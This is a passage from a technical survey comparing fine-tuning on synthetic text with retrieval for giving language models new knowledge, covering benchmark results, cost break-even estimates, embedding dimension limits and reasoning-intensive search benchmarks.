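In 2026, two groups repeated the comparison with hundreds or thousands of times as much training text as source text. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading test, and had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite each one 3,200 times. They used seven fixed prompts, which asked for such things as a list of implications, a case study or a conversation between two readers. They then trained the same model on the resulting 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the originals.

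Its closed-book score rose from 31.3% to 91.27%. The untrained model scored 91.38% when given the correct passage in its context, so on this test training worked about as well as retrieval that never misses. The score depended heavily on the amount of generated text. Five texts per passage had given only 58.2%, and 27 had given 70.7%.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, compared training with a full retrieval system, in which an embedding search picked 128 chunks and a re-ranker cut them to 8. They first tried four existing ways of generating training text, including EntiGraph and Active Reading. With up to 700 million tokens, all four levelled off below retrieval. Their own recipe mixes two kinds of text in equal parts. Half consists of questions with short explained answers, and half of Active Reading documents, each written with a particular question in mind.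 The results on stories (QuALITY), medical records (LongHealth) and company filings (FinanceBench) were:

| Test | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
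| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by 1 to 5 points. Leads this small could come from practice with the generated questions, because the retrieval system used the original model, which had not trained on any of them. Han and colleagues found that training on generated questions about medical records improved a model's answers about the stories, so such training partly builds a general habit of recalling and explaining. Nobody has tested a retrieval system whose model had that practice but had not trained on the facts.

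The last column is more convincing because the combination beat either method alone in every row. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for EntiGraph, where training alone came close to a strong retrieval system and adding retrieval helped further. Ovadia and colleagues had found the opposite on new events. Their Mistral model scored 87.5% with retrieval alone and 83.0% with retrieval after training on the paraphrases. They suspected that fine-tuning had damaged some of the model's other abilities. Han and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training to limit such damage, which may be one reason their combination worked.

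### The same sentences, indexed and trained

The most closely matched comparison comes from *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a project with a different aim. Developers often release models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. *In-Cell Learning* stores new facts by moving each weight slightly, but never far enough to round to a different level. Rounding the trained weights therefore gives back the released file exactly, which is useful if someone has tested or certified that file.

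The comparison used 2,000 facts from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, limited to subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 300 views a month. Each fact was written in three sentences. Training went through these sentences 24 times, with a tenth of the batches drawn from ordinary Wikipedia text. The search index held the same sentences along with 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. The models, two sizes of Qwen3, had to write their answers rather than choose from a list. Without the added training or retrieval, both got about 16% right.

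In a second version of the index, the researchers placed each sentence in the middle of one of the unrelated paragraphs to imitate documents split into chunks.

| Method | 1.7B model | 4B model | Prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean index, keyword search, top 1 | 97.1% | 97.3% | 92 |
| Clean index, keyword search, top 5 | 97.7% | 98.3% | 397 |
| Chunked index, keyword search, top 5 | 73.8% | 74.9% | 827 |
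| Chunked index, embedding search, top 5 | 40.5% | 41.6% | 686 |
| Chunked index, correct chunks supplied | 97.5% | 98.0% | 754 |
| Trained weights, no search | 81.8% | 89.8% | 75 |
| Trained weights, clean index, keyword top 5 | 97.2% | 99.0% | 397 |
| Trained weights, chunked index, keyword top 5 | 81.4% | 92.1% | 827 |

With the clean index, keyword search ranked a sentence containing the answer first for 98% of the questions, and the models almost always used it correctly. Retrieval was clearly better than training here, and adding one retrieved sentence made the prompt only 17 tokens longer. With chunks, the top five keyword results contained the answer for just 80% of questions, and the top five embedding results for 49%. Both models did well when given the correct chunks, so the search caused most of the errors. A real manual would be easier to search than these chunks, because the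 text around a sentence about cents in the Lark manual would also be about Lark.

Liu and colleagues say that using both routes beats either one when a model is large enough to ignore a bad chunk, but the scores support a narrower claim. With the clean index, adding trained weights to retrieval changed the scores little. With chunks, five search results raised the trained 4B model's score from 89.8% to 92.1% but did not improve the 1.7B model's. A single search result lowered the scores of both trained models, to 85.4% and 78.5%, because a wrong chunk could lead a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

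Combining the routes helped much more on two-hop questions about another set of facts. Search alone had to find two sentences. With three keyword results, it scored 86% when the index held only relevant sentences and 68% once the researchers added the 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. A trained model with one retrieved sentence scored 96%, because the sentence supplied the first step and the weights supplied the second. In separate runs on 73 two-hop questions, trained 1.7B models with no search averaged only 9%, although they answered about 95% of the single-fact questions. For question B, this suggests that a model trained on the Lark manual might still benefit from having the release note in its context.

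Training also made the model worse at predicting other text, a problem retrieval avoids. After the 1.7B model learned a set of 291 facts, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose from 28.7 to about 44 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. An ordinary LoRA update merged into the weights raised it less, to about 35.

### How to divide a body of text

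All these studies add facts to a finished model. A developer who trains a model from scratch must first decide how to split the available text between pretraining and an external store. Singh and colleagues studied this choice by training models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. For each question, an embedding search added five passages to the prompt.

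They fitted one formula to the results on each of nine tests. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. L measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answer, so lower is better:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/(10N))^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

P(N, D) is the result without retrieval, which improves with more weights or more pretraining. The part after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval, and C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted to the data. A positive δ means that larger models gain less, and a positive ζ means that models with more pretraining per weight gain less. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. On Natural Questions, δ was 0.60 and ζ was 0.26. If the store stays the same, tripling both the number of weights and the amount of pretraining text multiplies the gain by 3^(−0.60), or about 0.52.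 Ten times as much pretraining per weight multiplies it by 10^(−0.26), or about 0.55. The formula's predictions had an average error of 6.3% on results that the researchers had held back from the fit.

In the median case, a store with one token per weight gave 91% of the largest gain observed, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. For the 1-billion-weight model, that is a store of a billion tokens, or 1% of the 100 billion used in its longest pretraining run. Below about five pretraining tokens per weight, adding text to pretraining helped more than adding it to the store. Above that ratio, each token in the store could typically replace several pretraining tokens.

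A developer may not need to divide the text. Singh and colleagues also built stores from text that the models had already trained on, and in models with at least 728 million weights, these stores gave 72% to 92% of the gain from stores of unseen text. Much of retrieval's value in these tests therefore came from making familiar information easier to use, which is consistent with models storing many facts that they can't reliably recall. This probably doesn't apply to Lark 4, because the tests cover the kind of general knowledge that web pages repeat, and a model trained before the release has never seen the cents rule.

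The choice of measure also changed the conclusion. When the researchers fitted the formula to error rates on the six multiple-choice tests, both δ and ζ turned negative on all six, meaning that larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. The two results are compatible because a passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable. Error rates are the better guide to which models will answer more questions correctly.

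### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot once, while retrieval adds a little to the cost of every question. Han and colleagues use a standard approximation in which a model performs about 2 arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and about 6 to train on one. Suppose a model with M weights writes D tokens of training text, and a model with N weights trains on them once. If retrieval would add T tokens to each prompt, the two routes cost the same after Q questions:

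Q = (2MD + 6ND) / (2NT)

From their curves for the story test, Han and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 needs training text 142 times as long as the source to match retrieval. For a model of that size and the 200,000-token Lark manual, that is 28.4 million tokens. This example assumes that a 70-billion-weight model generates the training text, as in most of Han and colleagues' experiments, and that retrieval adds four 1,000-token chunks to each question, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

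- Writing the text: 2 × 70 billion × 28.4 million ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations
- Training on it: 6 × 8 billion × 28.4 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸
- Extra cost per question with retrieval: 2 × 8 billion × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³

Q = (5.3 × 10¹⁸) / (6.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 83,000 questions

Training is cheaper only if people ask more than about 83,000 questions before the manual changes. Each new release restarts the count, so retrieval is the obvious choice for a small library with monthly releases. A payments company with millions of support requests might consider training.

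The break-even point depends heavily on the length of the retrieved text. If retrieval adds only 750 tokens, it rises to about 445,000 questions. If the developers put the whole manual into every prompt, it falls to about 1,700. Caching raises that last figure, because a provider can save its work on a prompt's opening and reuse it. *Models & Pricing*, a price list from the AI company Thinking Machines, sets cached input for a model called Inkling at 17% of the ordinary price. At that discount, the break-even point for putting the whole manual in the prompt is about 9,800 questions. Caching saves less with ordinary retrieval, because different questions bring up different chunks.

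The calculation assumes that both routes give equally good answers of equal length, and that the 142-fold estimate holds for a software manual. It counts one pass over the training text, and a second pass would raise the first result to about 105,000 questions. It leaves out the search itself, which adds little computation here. Even with an 8-billion-weight embedding model, indexing the manual takes about as much as processing the extra input for 50 questions. The calculation also leaves out more substantial work on the training side, where developers have to try different settings, mix in old text, check what the model has forgotten and host their own version of it. Including these would raise the break-even point.

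Shorter prompts don't guarantee faster answers. In the chunked test by Liu and colleagues, the trained 4B model took 0.71 seconds per question with a 75-token prompt, while the original model took 0.39 seconds with 827 tokens. This is probably because their prototype computes the weight adjustment as a separate step, which an ordinary fine-tuned model wouldn't need.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

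Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and it isn't clear which route benefits more from scale. Larger models learn from less text. Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion weights needs training text 102 times as long as the source, while one with 1.7 billion needs text 813 times as long. But Singh and colleagues found that larger models also gained more accuracy from retrieved passages.

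In all of these comparisons, the system ran one query, took a fixed number of results and answered. It couldn't check whether something was missing and search again, as many current systems can. The comparisons therefore probably understate what retrieval can do, especially for multi-hop questions.

The questions were mostly short and often multiple-choice, so it is hard to tell knowledge from good guessing. Mistral scored 48% on questions about events it could not have known about. On MultiHop-RAG, a set of open-ended questions about news articles that Tang, Wang and colleagues also used, Llama 3 8B answered 73% correctly without being given the articles or trained on them. A gain on such a test can be real, but part of the starting score does not depend on the documents.

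Almost every test also used questions whose answers the documents state or nearly state, like question A. A few required the model to combine two facts. None required it to write a program that depends on a rule the request doesn't mention, as task C does, so a high score in these comparisons is weak evidence that either route would produce a correct sales report.

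## Why search misses what a reasoning task needs

Search ranks documents by how closely they resemble the query, not by how much they help with the task. For question A, and for nearly all the questions in the comparisons above, the sentence that helps is also the one most like the question. In many tasks that need reasoning, other documents resemble the query more closely than the helpful ones do, and search does far worse.

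### Similarity and usefulness

A document is relevant to a task if having it in the context makes a correct result more likely. In the notation used earlier, document d is relevant to a question when

p(correct answer | question, d; weights) > p(correct answer | question; weights)

BM25 and embedding search rank text by how closely it resembles the question, not by whether it helps answer it. Both work well as long as the text that resembles a question also tends to answer it.

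In Question B, the customer's message about a $1,250 lunch and the release note about integer cents share no distinctive words. Their topics also differ, since the message is about a wrong bill and the note is about a data format. A search would probably return pages on duplicate charges, taxes and refunds, which resemble the message but don't explain the error. The note looks relevant only to someone who already suspects that a program is reading cents as dollars.

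The same thing happens in online shops. *Large Reasoning Embedding Models* (Tang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who searches for drinks more invigorating than tea. An ordinary embedding search returned mostly tea-based drinks, but the shopper wanted something like coffee or Red Bull.

### How many combinations an embedding can return

Better embedding models might fix this, though geometry may limit how much they can help. An embedding has a fixed number of entries, called its dimension. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proved that the dimension limits which sets of documents a top-k search can return, whatever the query.

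Suppose, for example, that each embedding has only two entries and a length of 1, so that every document is a point on a circle. Four pages of the Lark manual lie around the circle in this order: the cents rule, refunds, the time-zone rule, shop accounts. The query is also a point on the circle, and the inner product is highest for the pages nearest to it, so the top two are always neighbours. Only four of the six possible pairs are neighbours. Task C needs the cents rule and the time-zone rule, which are not neighbours, so no query can return them as its top two. A third entry solves the problem because the four pages can then be placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, where every pair has a point between them that is closer to both than to the other two pages.

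The general proof counts how many different queries fit in the embedding space. Suppose n documents have d-dimensional embeddings v of length 1, and for every set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. To leave room for small errors, each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than each document outside it.

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with query embeddings u_S and u_T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S.
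2. With query u_S, document i scores at least 2γ more than j. With u_T, it is the other way round. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.
3. Since v_i and v_j have length 1, their difference has length at most 2. So u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the query embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of them.

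The number of possible sets is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k documents out of n, so

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, a search system needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair of documents, 425 for any set of 100, and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The limit therefore matters when a search must be able to return any large set of documents, but it is not a practical obstacle to finding the two rules that task C needs.

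Weller and colleagues argued that the real requirement is much higher than this minimum. They trained vectors directly on the right answers, without using any text. To return every pair out of 100 documents, the vectors needed more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. By extrapolation, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for only about 250 million documents.

That estimate depends on the training loss. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, repeated the experiment with a different standard loss and found that close to five dimensions were enough for every pair, almost regardless of the number of documents. Five is the theoretical minimum. With so few dimensions, the margin can be tiny, so a slight error in a vector could make the result wrong. They also proved that the best possible margin needs a dimension that grows only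 in proportion to k log(n/k), which is slow enough for very large collections.

### LIMIT and what it measures

To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short documents about invented people. Each document lists what one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as apples. Every query has two right answers, both from the same group of 46 people. The 1,000 queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that group.

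The task is simple, yet the best embedding models struggled to find 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. BM25 was almost perfect because each query shares a word with the right documents. On a smaller version with only 46 documents, no embedding model found 60% of the right documents in its top 2 results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents in a single prompt.

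Keyword search handles synonyms poorly. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89%, while the score of Qwen3's embedding model fell by 39%.

Multi-vector search is a compromise between the two. It stores an embedding for every token, finds the best match in the document for each token of the query, and adds up the results:

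score(document, query) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

A single relevant word can then raise a document's score even if the rest of it is about other things. The multi-vector model that Weller and colleagues tested scored much higher than the single-vector models but well below BM25.

Embedding dimension can't be the main reason for the failures on LIMIT. The free-floating vectors handled the 46 documents with 12 dimensions, and the embedding models that failed had at least 1,024. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also points out that the theorem doesn't imply that LIMIT needs a large dimension.

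In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the query embeddings. They kept the stored document embeddings fixed and computed an embedding for each query that would retrieve the right documents. These computed embeddings reached a recall of 95% or more on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the embeddings that trained models produced for the same queries rarely reached 50%. Computing them requires knowing the right documents in advance, so their recall is only an upper bound. But the results show that a suitable query embedding almost always exists and that the models fail to produce it.

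Fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 70% of the LIMIT queries gave it perfect recall on those but 6.8% on the rest, although all 46 documents had appeared in training. A multi-vector model trained the same way reached 99.8% on the held-out queries. Wikum and colleagues also built a task in which a small network could embed every query correctly, and proved that a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network. Nobody knows how closely real questions resemble this artificial task.

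Task C is also difficult because its two rules have little to do with each other. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) tested four retrievers on questions with several right documents, and all four did worse the further apart those documents' embeddings were. Searching for each rule separately would avoid this, but the searcher would have to know there are two rules to find.

### Tests that require reasoning

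LIMIT involves no reasoning, unlike *RAR-b* (Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed, 2024), an early test of whether retrievers can reason. *RAR-b* turns 17 existing datasets, on subjects such as common sense, mathematics and code, into 12 search tasks. Each question is a query, and the retriever has to find the right answer among the answers to all the other questions, often hundreds of thousands of them. The retrievers of the time did poorly, and adding an instruction that explained the task often made them worse. Off-the-shelf re-rankers also failed, but they were easier to improve by fine-tuning than embedding models were. The test is harsh because the embedding has to do all the reasoning, whereas in practice a retriever only has to find text that helps a language model reason.

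*BRIGHT* (2024) comes closer to that and has become the main benchmark for this kind of search. It has 1,384 queries in 12 sets. Seven sets come from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and cover subjects from biology to robotics. The task in the other five is to find code documentation, solved programming or mathematics problems that use the same idea as the query, or a theorem that applies to it.

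The benchmark is hard because of how its builders chose documents for the StackExchange questions. According to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), annotators followed the links in accepted or highly rated answers and kept the pages that the answers depended on. They then used Google to find pages on the same topic that did not meet the need, and added those as decoys. As a result, many wrong documents look just as close to the question as the right ones, which are those that helped somebody answer it.

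The usual measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100. It is higher when the top ten results include more of the relevant documents and rank them nearer the top. The scores below are for a single search with the original question. RaDeR's score comes from *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), and the rest come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Retriever | Type | BRIGHT score |
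|---|---|---|
| BM25 | keyword search | 14.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | general embedding | 17.9 |
| GritLM (7B) | general embedding | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | general embedding | 23.7 |
| ReasonIR-8B | trained for reasoning | 24.4 |
| RaDeR (7B) | trained for reasoning | 25.5 |
| RTriever-4B | trained for reasoning | 27.7 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 | trained for reasoning | 30.6 |
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | trained for reasoning | 33.8 |

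The first three already existed when BRIGHT came out in July 2024, so the best score for a single search has since risen from the low twenties to the mid-thirties.

Better training data explains much of the rise. ReasonIR generated long queries that take reasoning to match, along with decoy documents, and RaDeR used a language model's attempts at mathematics problems. For RTriever, Zhao and colleagues had a model turn short web queries into detailed ones, write a full answer to each, and split the answer into two or three separate points. The model then wrote one supporting passage for each point and an equal number of decoys that stay on topic but omit the needed point. After training on 140,000 such examples, a 4-billion-weight model outperformed all the general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion weights in the comparison.

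These numbers understate how well search works, because some of BRIGHT's labels are poor. Zhao and colleagues asked experts to check the documents labeled as correct for the StackExchange questions, and many turned out to be only weakly related to the question. The experts removed these and added better ones. On the corrected set, BGE-Reasoner scored 68.0 and BM25 scored 40.3. But the corrected set uses a different measure, which also rewards covering several parts of an answer, so it isn't clear how much of the change in scores comes from the labels. ReasonIR, which beat every general model on BRIGHT, ranked eleventh of thirteen on the corrected set.

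### Reasoning before and after the search

Another approach is to reason about the question before searching. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a query about tourist attractions in "the state next to Florida". A language model can rewrite the query to name Georgia and Alabama, and an ordinary search can then find the attractions. This works here because the model's weights already contain the geography.

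Tang, Lv and colleagues combined the two steps in one model for a large Chinese shopping site. For a difficult query, the model first writes a short list of keywords, then computes the embedding from both the query and the keywords. To make the training examples, they ran each query through an ordinary retriever with and without keywords, and kept only products that were retrieved only with the keywords and that a separate model judged relevant.

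Such reasoning can also make search worse than no reasoning at all. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Matters*, found that training a model to produce good embeddings can damage its ability to write, making its reasoning repetitive, generic or wrong. In one case the reasoning confused coral reefs with the Coral Reef Casino. With training that guards against this damage, their 4-billion-weight model beat the embedding model it was built from by an average of 2.8 points across 22 datasets, including BRIGHT. The gain is useful but small compared with the gap that remains.

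Re-ranking applies reasoning after the search. Given both the customer's message and the release note, a re-ranker can work out that reading cents as dollars would make a bill a hundred times too high. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) reports that Gemini Embedding 2 scored 20 on BRIGHT's set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 scored 84 by re-ranking a large pool of candidates. But that pool was guaranteed to include the right problems. A re-ranker can't recover a document that the search left out, and for question B the release note might not even be in the top hundred results.

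### Knowing what to look for

A query has to contain something like "Lark amount unit" to find the cents note, and a model would only write that query if it had already guessed the cause of the error. The guess is fairly easy in question B, because an error of exactly a hundredfold suggests cents to anyone who has worked with prices, and a language model's weights hold that association too. Task C is harder because there is no symptom to start from. A model might still look up time zones, since they cause errors in daily reports in many systems. But if Lark had an unusual rule, such as giving refunds the date of the original sale, neither the request nor general knowledge would suggest a query about it.

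This problem is extreme in scientific research. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 computer scientists about 207 of their own recent projects. For each project, the scientists checked a description of the initial research question, along with narrower questions from particular subfields. They then marked which earlier papers had helped the project or could have helped it. A system has to find those papers among 191,000, using only the initial question. The table shows recall at 20.

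| System | Main question | Subfield questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (general) | 37% | 51% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (general) | 38% | 46% |
| ReasonEmbed (trained for reasoning) | 33% | 40% |
| Inf-Retriever-v1-Pro (trained for reasoning) | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 agent, repeated search | 37% | 43% |
| o3 agent, repeated search | 33% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 agent, repeated search | 51% | 49% |

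The retrievers trained for reasoning did no better than the best general ones, so gains on BRIGHT don't necessarily carry over to other kinds of usefulness. The subfield scores may slightly favour Qwen3-Embedding-8B, because it and BM25 supplied the uncited papers that the researchers judged. Any such bias hardly affects the main questions, because 95% of the marked papers there came from the project's own citations. The specialised retrievers had no advantage on those questions either.

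Similarity to the question did not predict which papers had helped. The papers that the researchers rejected were at least as close to the question, in both wording and embedding, as the ones they chose. Rewriting the question didn't help much either. Adding terms to it raised recall by 4 points on the main questions but lowered it by 5 on the subfield ones. HyDE, a method in which a model writes an abstract for an imaginary ideal paper and searches with that, lowered recall by 17 to 22 points, perhaps because the model had to invent the missing idea.

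One experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to testing the circularity directly. They gave an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash the title and abstract of the finished paper, which summarize the solution. Its recall on the main questions rose from 39% to 50%. Memory of the paper doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the same model reached only 31% with the title and abstract but no search tool. On the subfield questions, adding the title and abstract raised recall by only 2 points.

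The labels have limits because the researchers were judging with hindsight. In a small check on one project, co-authors picked out 43% to 60% of the papers the first author had marked. So probably no one could get a perfect score, though the co-authors did far better than the search systems.

### Searching again

A person who doesn't know what to look for can search, read the results and try again with better words. An agent can do the same, and experiments from 2026 show when this works.

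The most encouraging results come from Zhao and colleagues. They gave GPT-5-mini 175 of their corrected StackExchange questions and a search tool that returned five passages at a time, and GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. After one search, answers averaged 3.67 with BM25 and 3.95 with BGE-Reasoner. When the agent could decide when to stop searching, answers averaged 4.42 with BM25 after 5.7 searches, and 4.43 with BGE-Reasoner after 5.1. BM25, a simple keyword search, caught up with the best retriever because the agent's later queries contained the right technical terms, though it needed slightly more searches. Some of the improvement may come from the model's weights, since the questions are public and cover general knowledge, and an agent would have no such help with Lark 4.

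Repeated searches in the logs also got stuck. In one run, twelve searches returned 60 results but only 28 different passages, because reworded queries kept bringing up the same material. In another, all seven searches covered only one half of a two-part question about climate data. A third agent ran thirteen searches on a robotics question without finding either of the right documents, then wrongly concluded that the software plugin in question was obsolete.

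Tchuindjo and colleagues tested harder cases, which they call oblique queries, where the property that makes a document relevant hardly shows in its wording. Two of the five tasks are finding tweets that imply a certain opinion without stating it, and finding other writing by whoever wrote a given passage. All the searches below used Gemini Embedding 2. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, searched four times and took notes in between. In the last column, GPT-5.2 ranked a pool of several hundred candidates, to which the researchers had added any correct documents that were missing. The scores are nDCG@10.

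| Task | One search | Rewritten query | Four searches | Ranking a pool with the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that imply an opinion | 13.2 | 13.9 | 21.5 | 43.6 |
| Chat logs with a certain AI failure | 9.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 43.1 |
| Maths problems solved by the same method | 14.7 | 18.5 | 20.7 | 32.9 |
| Passages by the same author | 16.4 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 51.5 |
| A half-remembered exchange in Congress | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.3 | 91.3 |

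GPT-5.2 could often recognise the right documents when it had them, but its searches rarely found them. Its scores in the last column may be somewhat too high for the first three tasks, because GPT-5, a closely related model, had helped to decide which documents were right. The last two tasks don't have this problem, since authorship or the original transcript determines the right documents, and they have the widest gaps.

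Repeated search tripled the score for the exchanges in Congress and raised it by more than half for the tweets. In both cases, the agent could try different phrasings that the hidden text might contain. Repeated search barely helped with the chat logs, where the failure is spread over a long conversation and never named. It made results worse for passages by the same author, probably because turning a passage into search terms keeps its topic but discards its style, which was the only useful clue.

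In ScholarCatalyst, agents built on GPT-4.1 and o3 did no better than a single embedding search, even though they had that search as a tool. ScholarCatalyst used these older models because their training ended before any of the projects' papers appeared. The Fable 5.1 agent did better on the main questions, but its training data may have included the finished papers, so it isn't clear how much of its lead comes from better searching. Even with that possible advantage, it missed about half of the papers it was meant to find.

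Repeated search therefore seems to work when each round turns up a clue for the next. For question B, a page about totals might mention a field called "amount", and searching for that word might lead to the release note. Without such a clue, an agent can only guess what to search for from the knowledge in its weights.

### Avoiding the guess

When a collection is small enough to go into the context whole, as the Lark manual is, nobody has to guess what to look for, because the cents rule and the time-zone rule come with it. (Whether the model then applies them is a separate problem.)

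For larger collections, a model can do some of the reasoning when it builds the index. Tchuindjo and colleagues did something similar to create their test. Before writing queries about AI failures, they had a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, process all 507,729 conversations and flag those that contained an error. A developer could likewise have a model process each Lark release note and write down what problems the release might cause. The index could then include the sentence about totals that look a hundred times too high, instead of the developer using it as training text as suggested earlier. A plain search for question B would have a good chance of finding it. The method covers only the problems that the model anticipates.

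## Why the right document may still not help

Suppose a search for question B does find the release note, or a developer puts the whole Lark manual into the prompt. The cents rule is now in the context, but the model may still blame the $1,250 lunch on a duplicate charge. Researchers study such errors by supplying the needed text themselves, which rules out a failed search as the cause.

### Separating finding from reasoning

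*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research community M-A-P, does this with a benchmark called DeR2. PhD students chose theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and turned each paper's main result into a question. They listed the concepts needed to derive the answer, such as theorems and formulas, and collected documents that explain each one. They also added decoy documents that cover the same topic but contain none of the concepts, and no document in either group states the answer.

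Fourteen models answered the questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model received | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| The question and the list of concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| The question and the relevant documents | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
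| The question, relevant documents and decoys | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Having to find the concepts in relevant documents lowered scores by 12.5 points on average, and the decoys lowered them by another 11.7. Even with the concepts listed, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, and finding the right text could not have prevented those errors.

Twelve of the fourteen models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. According to the paper, this happens because a model drops a workable line of reasoning once documents appear, then fails to build a complete one from the documents. But all fourteen did better with only the relevant documents than with none, so the mere presence of documents doesn't seem to cause the problem. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did better with the full set than with none, and GPT-5.2's score fell by only 0.3 points when the decoys were added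 to the relevant documents.

Some of the loss may come from how the test shortened long documents. Because some models couldn't take the full set of documents, a program cut any text over 30,000 characters down to its first and last 15,000. Many theoretical papers are longer than that, so the program could have removed a theorem from the middle. If the limit applied to all the documents joined together, the decoys would also have displaced relevant text.

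The paper describes two other kinds of error. In one, a model recognises a procedure in a document, such as the steps of an algorithm, but replaces it with a familiar shortcut. In the other, it has all the concepts but uses only some of them, applies them in the wrong order or loses track of an intermediate result. Accuracy fell as the number of required concepts grew, even when the model had the full list.

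A further check compared the reasoning of five of the models with the list of required concepts. Their reasoning used 28% of the concepts when they had only the question, still 28% when they had the relevant documents, and 69% when they had the list. The models seem to have taken few of the needed concepts from the documents. However, another language model did the matching, and it may have missed some of what the documents contributed, since the documents did raise these five models' scores.

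### Earlier models and nearest neighbours

Older models had trouble both finding text and using it. In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) used questions that require combining several simple statements. For example, a model can infer what type of body Phobos is from "Phobos orbits Mars", "Mars is a kind of planet" and "Moons orbit planets".

With an embedding search and the language model Flan-T5, the search missed at least one needed statement for about 85% of 340 questions. Flan-T5 answered 19% of those questions correctly, compared with 34% when the search found every needed statement. The search was therefore the larger problem, but fixing it would still have left most answers wrong. The scoring counted words shared with the expected answer, so it marked down correct answers that were worded differently. Larger models also did better.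 The version with 11 billion weights scored 51.8 when it had to combine the statements and 59.7 when it was given a sentence stating the conclusion.

An older design, the nearest-neighbour language model, uses retrieval at every token. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced it. The system processes a large text in advance and, for each position, stores the model's internal state and the token that came next. While writing, it finds the stored states closest to the current one and mixes their next tokens into the model's prediction:

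p(next token) = λ · p_lookup + (1 − λ) · p_model

Here p_lookup gives more probability to tokens that followed the closest states, and λ sets the weight of the lookup.

This improves next-token prediction. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) gave Llama 2 7B a store of 3,940 mathematics textbooks. Its perplexity on mathematical text fell from 7.90 to 7.23, but its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, also fell, from 14.8% to 13.5%. Across three models, the lookup helped with simple tasks such as classifying reviews but mostly left reasoning scores unchanged or lowered them. When the researchers tuned λ on examples from two of the question sets, the best value was close to zero, which effectively switches the lookup off.

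In one example, someone has three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and the question is how many instruments that makes. The model alone correctly answered 11, but the model combined with the lookup answered 10. The lookup had found passages in which the next token was the right kind, a number, including a scheduling problem with a completion time of 10. But no stored passage contained the sum that the question required.

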